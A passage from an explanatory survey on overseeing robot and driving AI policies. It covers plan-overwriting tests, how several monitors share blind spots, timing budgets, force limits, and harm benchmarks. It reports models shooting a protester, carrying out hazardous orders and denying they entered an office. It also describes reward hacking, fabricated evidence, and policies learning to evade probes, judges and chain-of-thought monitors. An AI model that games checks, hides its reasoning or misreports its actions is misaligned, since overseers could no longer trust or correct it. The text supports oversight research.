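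| Objects swapped | Written by the policy from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written by the policy from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and differ only in the plan. A correct plan raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks, so the plan clearly affects what this robot does. But Trinh and colleagues had predicted that a correct plan would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, and it was still 38 points below normal. The instruction seems to affect the motor commands independently of the plan, although some of the shortfall may come from giving the network two contradictory texts.

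The second row is more worrying for an overseer. When the plan named the wrong objects, the robot still did what the instruction asked in about three out of four episodes, so anyone who predicted its behaviour from the plan would usually have been wrong. However, many of the wrong objects weren't in the scene, so the robot often couldn't have followed the false plan.

Driving models responded much less to their text. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reasoning of several models with texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory never changed, and OpenREAD's didn't change as long as the model had the camera images. This test covered a single scene, so it proves only that this can happen.

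Chembu and colleagues also gave 13 models questions about causes in a driving scene, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Accuracy on these questions barely correlated with trajectory error (−0.1). With only 13 models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports a similar pattern when the researchers removed inputs from driving models. Planning scores changed only slightly without the written reasoning but dropped sharply without information about the car's own state and its route. The researchers hypothesize that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't drive the planning. However, removing the reasoning only tests whether a model needs it, and a model that plans well without its reasoning might still follow false reasoning if given it.

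Another method is to cut the reasoning short. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a robot policy that writes *N* steps of reasoning before it outputs an action *A*. The researchers force it to act after only *i* steps, which gives an action Aᵢ, and measure the distance

|Aᵢ − A|

summed over the components of the action. A large distance means that the later steps changed the action. The distance was notably small when the policy wrote no reasoning at all, so it would have done much the same thing without any text. The paper's explanation is that the policy started from OpenVLA, which had already learned to act without reasoning.

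### Why the results differ

One reason is probably that the plan matters more when the images leave more of the task undetermined. In Trinh and colleagues' scene, ten tasks were possible, and only language could specify which one to do. In an earlier version of their experiment, swapping the objects in the plan reduced success by 19.3 points on these tasks, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets of tasks, where the scene determined more of what to do. On an ordinary road, the car's speed, route and camera images largely determine what it should do in the next few seconds, so a driving model can usually ignore its text and still drive nearly as well.

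Whether actions follow the plan also depends on the model's design. Trinh and colleagues cite another group's test, which paired plans with mismatched instructions. The GraspVLA policy completed the plan's task in 94 percent of those trials and the instruction's task in none. By contrast, π0.5 needed extra training before it responded much to ARC's contradictory text. An overseer can't assume that a result for one robot or set of tasks applies to another.

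The kitchen robot's developers could run the test themselves. They put the mug by the sink and the jar, filled with cold water, beside the kettle. Then they overwrite the plan, first with "pick up the mug" and then with "pick up the jar", and change the instruction to one that matches neither plan, such as "tidy up".

| Overwritten plan | If the arm follows the plan | If it follows its habit |
|---|---|---|
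| "Pick up the mug" | Goes to the sink | Goes to the kettle |
| "Pick up the jar" | Goes to the kettle | Goes to the kettle |

They need the first row because a robot that always reaches beside the kettle appears to obey "pick up the jar" when the jar is there. They also have to run the test in scenes like the ones where they want to rely on the plan.

A plan can also cause an action while being wrong about the world. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, distinguish reasoning that fits the model's decision from reasoning that fits the image. If the robot writes "the mug is beside the kettle", reaches there because of that sentence, and picks up the jar, its text is causally faithful even though it misdescribes the scene.

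### Robots run by models that can explain themselves

General language models can describe what they are doing in fluent English, but good written answers don't guarantee good actions. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested five Claude models from Anthropic in six everyday situations. The models nearly always responded well to written descriptions of the situations, but when they controlled a simulated robot in those situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs.

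In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. Even a truthful account from the robot would be weaker evidence than a plan, because an account given afterwards can't have caused the action it describes.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so 62 and 30 percent aren't estimates of how often this would happen in real use. The gap between the text and robot results is still a warning about how developers test plans, because a model that correctly answers "should a robot hand a toddler a knife?" may fail to recognise the knife or the toddler through a camera.

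In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested what models do when something interrupts a simple task. Their simulated robot carried a gun and had to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone in these tests. This is a problem for a check like SEAL's because "deliver the package" remained an accurate description of the task throughout. A judge that compared only the first and last images with that sentence could have passed a run in which the robot shot someone.

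### What an overseer can use a plan for

The most straightforward use of a written plan is to refuse bad ones. If the kitchen robot writes "carry the jar of fat to the breakfast table", a person or a language model can block the next movement. Stopping the robot works whether or not the text would have caused the movement, and if the text had no effect, the robot has only paused unnecessarily. Replacing the sentence with a better one is riskier because it works only if the controller follows its text. In Trinh and colleagues' test, a corrected plan recovered a little over half of the lost success. Anyone who can rewrite the plan can also misuse that access, and a filter that screens only the user's instructions won't detect it.

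An overseer can also check whether the agent's actions depart from a good plan, even if the plan didn't cause those actions. If the plan is "pick up the mug" and the gripper is closing on a jar, something is wrong. The overseer can compare the plan with a simulated outcome, as SEAL does, or with real camera images once the arm is moving. This needs a judge that can tell a jar from a mug and answer before the harm is done. GPT-4o took seven to ten seconds, which was often too slow.

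Neither use covers what the controller does below the plan's level of detail. The plan "Put the mug in the tub" fits both a robot that carries the mug safely and one that swings it past a child's face. A more detailed plan would cover more of the movement, but the developers would have to test each added claim by overwriting it. The overseer still has to directly monitor whatever the plan leaves out, such as the arm's path and the force of its grip, or limit it with a separate safety filter.

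## Combining the checks, and what happens when agents are trained against them

Every check in the earlier sections misses some failures, so an overseer will probably run several at once. A second check is most useful when it catches failures that the first one misses.

### What a second monitor adds

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss a given failure with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as a blocked camera. The shared cause is present in 5 percent of failures, and both monitors miss all of those. In the other 95 percent, each monitor misses independently with a probability *q*, which has to bring its total back to 10 percent:

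0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, so *q* ≈ 0.053

The chance that both miss is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or about 5.3 percent. The second monitor now removes about half of the missed failures instead of nine-tenths. A third or a tenth monitor with the same weakness would hardly help, because the rate can't fall below 5 percent.

A second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor flags 5 percent of successful runs and the robot reacts to either one, it will react to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent of those runs, assuming independent false alarms. For a robot that fails in 20 of 1,000 episodes, the second monitor in the shared-cause example would catch about one more failure and raise about 47 more false alarms. If the monitors' errors are independent, requiring both to agree would cut false alarms to 0.25 percent of successful runs but miss 19 percent of failures.

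An overseer can also run a fast monitor on every action chunk and have a slower vision-language judge check only the chunks that the monitor flags. This saves computation, but the judge misses any failure that the fast monitor doesn't flag. In the jar of hot fat example, a monitor that reads only motor commands would flag nothing, so the judge would never run. The judge should therefore also run at set points, such as whenever the gripper closes, even if nothing has been flagged.

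### Why monitors miss the same failures

Monitors that work very differently can still catch many of the same failures. Huang and colleagues compared the failures that three detectors caught when π0.5 did simulated household tasks. ActProbe, which reads only motor commands, caught most of the failures that SAFE caught from internal activity and most of those that FIPER's novelty score caught from images. It also caught some that both missed. Adding either of the other detectors to ActProbe would have caught few additional failures in this test.

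The most basic shared cause of failure is the cameras. A novelty score, a probe, a world model and a vision-language judge may all depend on the same images, which don't record the temperature of the fat. If steam covers the lens, all four stop getting usable images at the same time.

Monitors may also share an encoder. FIPER's novelty score and most probes start from numbers the policy has already computed, so both may miss the difference between a jar and a mug if the policy never learned to represent it. A separate safety encoder, like the one in Mootz and colleagues' maze, can reduce this overlap.

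Checks can also miss the same problems because they learn from the same kind of failure label, and this shared cause is harder to notice. SAFE, ActProbe and ReAP use different inputs, but all three learn from labels that record only whether the robot completed its task. If the robot swings a mug past a child's face but still completes the task, the labels count that as a success.

An overseer can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same staged failures and calculating the share of one monitor's misses that the other catches. In the example above, this share is 90 percent if the misses are independent and only 47 percent with the shared cause. The staged failures have to include wrong-goal behaviour, since two monitors may make independent errors on dropped mugs and still both miss every wrong-goal failure involving a jar.

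### After the alarm

An alarm helps only if the robot then does something safer. The four main responses suit different situations:

| Response | What it requires | With the jar of hot fat |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold still | A position the robot can hold safely | Works before the gripper closes, but later leaves the robot holding the jar |
| Retreat | A clear path and a tested fallback controller | The robot has to carry the jar back and put it down safely |
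| Ask a person | Someone who can answer, and a safe way to wait | The person can identify the mistake, if the robot has stopped in time |
| Replan | A policy with the right goal | The new plan probably takes the jar too |

These can be combined. The robot might pause for two seconds after a weak alarm while a slower judge checks the scene, and call a person only if the judge also detects a problem. At a false alarm rate of 9.75 percent, 1,000 episodes would bring about 96 unnecessary reactions. Two-second pauses would take up about three minutes in total, while having a person spend two minutes on each would take up more than three hours.

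The time available for checking a chunk of commands depends on when the robot needs its next command. Most of the robots in π0.7's tests take 50 commands a second, one every 20 milliseconds. A new chunk may replace the current one after 15 commands, or 300 milliseconds. If the policy takes 67 milliseconds to compute the next chunk, as π0.5 did in Liu and colleagues' tests, 233 milliseconds remain for checking it.

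| Check | Time it takes | Left of 20 ms, if it checks every command | Left of 233 ms, if it checks every chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 3 ms | 17 ms | 230 ms |
| ReAP's forecast | 14 ms | 6 ms | 219 ms |
| FFDC-WAM's verifier | 15 ms | 5 ms | 218 ms |
| Cao and Bansal's safety filter | 40 ms | None | 193 ms |
| RoboMonitor | About 200 ms | None | About 33 ms |
| Sentinel's consistency check with 256 samples | 1,450 ms | None | None |
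| GPT-4o as Sentinel's judge | 14,000 ms | None | None |

The timings come from different computers, so they are only a rough guide. Checks that run one after another share one time budget. Together, ActProbe, ReAP's forecast and Cao and Bansal's filter would take 57 milliseconds and leave 176.

A check that takes too long to approve a chunk can still stop the arm later, but the arm keeps moving in the meantime. If it moves at speed *v*, the check takes time *t* and the brakes slow the arm at a rate *a*, the arm travels

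distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

before it stops. At half a metre per second, with a 200-millisecond check and braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 centimetres. At half the speed it is 5.6 centimetres. A slower arm therefore makes every other check more useful.

### Limits that ignore the agent's reasons

A robot's low-level controller limits movement by capping the speed of each joint, cutting the motors when the force passes a threshold, or keeping the gripper inside a marked area. These limits apply whatever caused the movement, whether the policy mistook a jar for a mug or someone gave it a malicious order. Halving the speed also cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter, because the energy is proportional to the square of the speed.

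A chess-playing robot in Russia broke a child's finger during a game when it gripped the finger instead of a piece, according to an interview published by MIRMI, a robotics institute at the Technical University of Munich. MIRMI's robot arms sense contact and react, for example by stopping, and its researchers study how large a contact force can be without causing injury. A low enough force limit would have prevented the break even if the chess robot had still gripped the finger, because the limit doesn't depend on a network recognising a finger.

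In Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, a researcher argues for safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people. These zones need a sensor to locate the people. If that sensor is the policy's own camera, the zones have the same blind spots as the policy. A separate laser scanner would provide independent information.

Fixed limits can't catch harm that looks like ordinary work. The kitchen robot can carry hot fat to the breakfast table slowly, with a gentle grip and entirely within its permitted area. It can handle raw chicken and then a clean spoon, and each movement is acceptable even though the order is wrong. Tools also weaken the link between force and harm. Ten newtons spread over a square centimetre of skin is a light push, but the same force on a knife edge that touches a tenth of a square millimetre produces 1,000 times the pressure.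 A force limit low enough to make the knife safe would leave the robot unable to cut bread.

### RoboHarm and the agent's own restraint

Developers could do without some of these limits if the agent reliably refused to do harm. The evaluation firm Robocurve tested this in September 2026 with RoboHarm, giving AI models control of a pair of real robot arms and ordering them to do dangerous things. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports that the researchers made plain requests and didn't use jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

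There were five tasks: stabbing a baby doll, heating a can of compressed air on a burner, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, putting a power bank in water, and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into the same cup. Three policies attempted each task 20 times, for a total of 300 trials. Two were language models that sent commands to the arms, and MolmoAct2 was a VLA. The results come from Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*:

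| Policy | Trials | Hazardous tasks completed | Explicit safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 60 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 34 | 20 |
| MolmoAct2 | 100 | 6 | 0 |

Fable refused the doll task in all 20 trials but never refused on safety grounds in the other 80, where the danger came from pressure, electricity, a battery or chemicals. Some of the instructions left the danger unstated. In the chemical task, the instruction was only to pour both containers into one cup, so to recognize the danger the model had to read the labels and know what the mixture would do.

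MolmoAct2 completed the fewest tasks, mostly because it lacked the skill to carry them out. It had no way to refuse in words. Popular AI points out that a robot that reaches for the toaster and then fumbles hasn't shown that it recognised the danger. As VLAs become more skilled, they will fumble less often, but they won't start refusing the tasks they used to fumble.

RoboHarm is a small test, with five scenes and one wording for each order. It used a doll rather than a person, and the published records don't fully establish which appliances had power or what the containers held. It also tested obedience to bad orders, not the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. But 22 refusals in 300 trials is good evidence that an overseer shouldn't rely on the agent's restraint as the final safeguard. Earlier results support this conclusion. Lindahl (2025) describes tests in household settings, such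 as helping someone in a kitchen, in which every model failed when researchers prompted it toward physical harm, abuse or crime. The researchers called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

Restraint also varies between models. Kezin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Neon, controlling a simulated armed robot, shot a man in 20 of 30 runs of a scene where he was beating a warehouse worker. Three other models never shot anyone in any scene. Switching to a newer model may therefore remove restraint that the overseer was relying on, but it doesn't change a force limit in the motor controller.

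Popular AI recommends putting motion limits, emergency stops and interlocks below the model. An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. For example, a socket could cut the toaster's power when the gripper comes near. A workspace limit could keep the arm away from the burner. Neither would stop the robot from pouring the two chemicals into one cup. Preventing that requires something that can read the labels.

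### How training uses up a check

The checks described so far only monitor the policy. Developers can also train the policy on them, since training it to lower a score that predicts failure might make it fail less. But a check is evidence about a policy's goal only if policies with the wrong goal do worse on it, and training on the check can remove that difference.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 policies have the wrong goal. A check passes 95 percent of the policies with the right goal (855) and 20 percent of those with the wrong one (20), so about 2 percent of the policies that pass have the wrong goal. Now suppose developers train all 1,000 until they pass. If the training changed only what the check measures, 10 percent of the passing policies have the wrong goal, the same share as with no check. If the training also corrected some of the goals, the share is lower, but the overseer can't use the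 same check to find out how much lower.

### Checks that already serve as rewards

Several groups trained agents against such checks in 2026. Foutter and colleagues used Pinocchio, the critic that scores a driving planner's text and trajectory for consistency. For each of the five pairs it checks, Pinocchio outputs a probability *c* that the pair is consistent, and the training reward includes log *c*. A pair lowers the reward by about 0.1 when *c* = 0.9 and by about 2.3 when *c* = 0.1.

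The planner trained with Pinocchio passed all five checks in 61.4 percent of cases, compared with 43.4 percent for a planner trained for accurate trajectories, though its trajectory error was slightly larger. It also inherited the critic's weaknesses. Pinocchio was least accurate on the two checks that involve the scene description, and on those two its planner did worse than one trained with a judge that compared the text with expert reasoning. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results, so a planner that had only learned to write what Gemini accepts would do well with both the critic and the final judge.

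Qiao and colleagues measured the gap between a WAM's video and Ctrl-World's prediction for the same commands, then rewarded the policy for making the two agree. They also rewarded it when Ctrl-World's last frame resembled a picture of the finished task. Success on the real arm rose from 43.4 to 75.1 percent, with gains on all four tasks. The policy evidently got better at the tasks, so training on a check can bring a policy closer to what its designers want.

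Their design kept both video networks fixed and trained only the part that generates actions. If the WAM could also have changed its video, it might have closed the gap by generating accurate video of its own failures. Even so, in tests on the laptop task, the rewards kept rising throughout training, while a classifier's estimate of success inside Ctrl-World peaked after about ten updates and then fell. Qiao and colleagues suspect that the policy had moved outside the conditions that Ctrl-World predicts well, and that its real performance may not have declined. Either way, a high reward late in training was weaker evidence of success than the same reward early on.

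Huang and colleagues used their failure score less directly, to end runs early while training a policy by reinforcement learning on one simulated task. ActProbe stopped runs that it predicted with high confidence would fail, so the policy could start again sooner. The policy reached the same final success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulator steps. The score was never part of the reward, which limits the pressure on the policy to satisfy it. Some pressure remains, because a run that ActProbe wrongly stops presumably gets no reward, so the policy learns slightly to avoid movements that lead ActProbe to stop a run.

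A policy that trains inside a learned simulator may also exploit the simulator's errors, as one of Yin and colleagues' policies did. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, reduce this risk with a second network that estimates how unreliable each generated video is. They multiply the reward *R* as follows:

new reward = (1 − α*H*) × *R*

Here *H* is the unreliability score, from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3, a chunk with a reward of 1 and an *H* of 0.5 receives 0.85. In simulated tests, the average success rate rose from 48.7 to 63.7 percent, compared with 60.9 percent for the best competing method. A real humanoid robot succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, up from 27. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that *H* is only a stand-in for physical accuracy. Because it is part of the reward, the policy could come to favour actions for which the simulator's mistakes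 look convincing.

### Satisfying the check instead of the aim

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) has an example of this failure. It trained a policy using only the verdicts of a vision-language model, which watched each attempt and judged whether the task was complete. The judged reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The judge often marked unfinished attempts as complete, and the policy learned to produce more of those attempts.

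A model can also reach the right result and falsify the evidence for it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that answered a question about a chart correctly and earned a high reward, but invented the visual evidence it cited. A robot's written plan could go wrong in the same way. If the robot is rewarded for a successful delivery and a plausible plan, it can earn the reward with a plan that played no part in the delivery.

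How easily a policy can satisfy a check without changing its aim probably depends on what the check measures. Suppose developers penalise the kitchen robot whenever a probe detects the jar in its internal activity. Training could make the robot leave the jar alone, or it could change the internal activity so that the robot still fetches the jar but the probe no longer detects it. A sensor that weighs whatever arrives at the breakfast table is harder to satisfy this way, because the robot has to change what it delivers. Text, predicted video and internal activity are easier to change without changing the behaviour.

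Korbak and colleagues make the same argument about chain of thought in language models. If developers penalise incriminating reasoning, the model may stop writing it down but continue the behaviour. Training has sometimes had this effect, mainly when the reward for results favoured the behaviour the monitor penalised. A robot policy's internal activity may be even easier to distort, because it is not constrained by the ordinary meanings of human language.

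### Keeping some of the evidence

Developers can freeze the judge so that training can't change it. Foutter and colleagues froze Pinocchio, and Qiao and colleagues froze both video networks. But the policy can still learn which mistakes a frozen judge misses. Pinocchio's weaknesses, for example, carried over to the planner.

A stronger protection is to keep some checks out of training. These should have different sensors, encoders and labels from the checks used as rewards, or the policy may learn to satisfy both. If the kitchen robot trains against a vision-language judge, the developers could keep readings from the scale under the breakfast table out of training. A robot that has learned to hide the jar behind its gripper could pass the judge, but the scale would still show a weight greater than a mug's.

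Held-out checks lose value with repeated use, even if no training algorithm receives their scores. Suppose a policy with the wrong goal has a 20 percent chance of passing. If every version has the wrong goal and the developers train a new one after each failure, the chance that one of the first five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, assuming independent results. The developers should record how many versions they tried and look for the cause of a failure before they retrain.

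They can also intervene by moving the mug or overwriting the plan, then check whether the action changes as it should. Consistent text is a poor substitute for these tests. The planner trained with Pinocchio had the best overall consistency score, but its text and trajectory seldom both changed in response to the painted hazards.

Developers can also base rewards on interventions. One of Foutter and colleagues' comparison planners was trained on a reward that involved swapping in other reasoning. It passed all five consistency checks 43.9 percent of the time, hardly more often than the planner trained only for accurate trajectories. If the kitchen robot's developers train it on scenes with the mug by the sink, they will need different scenes for the final test, such as a mug in the dishwasher and a jar of cold water by the sink.
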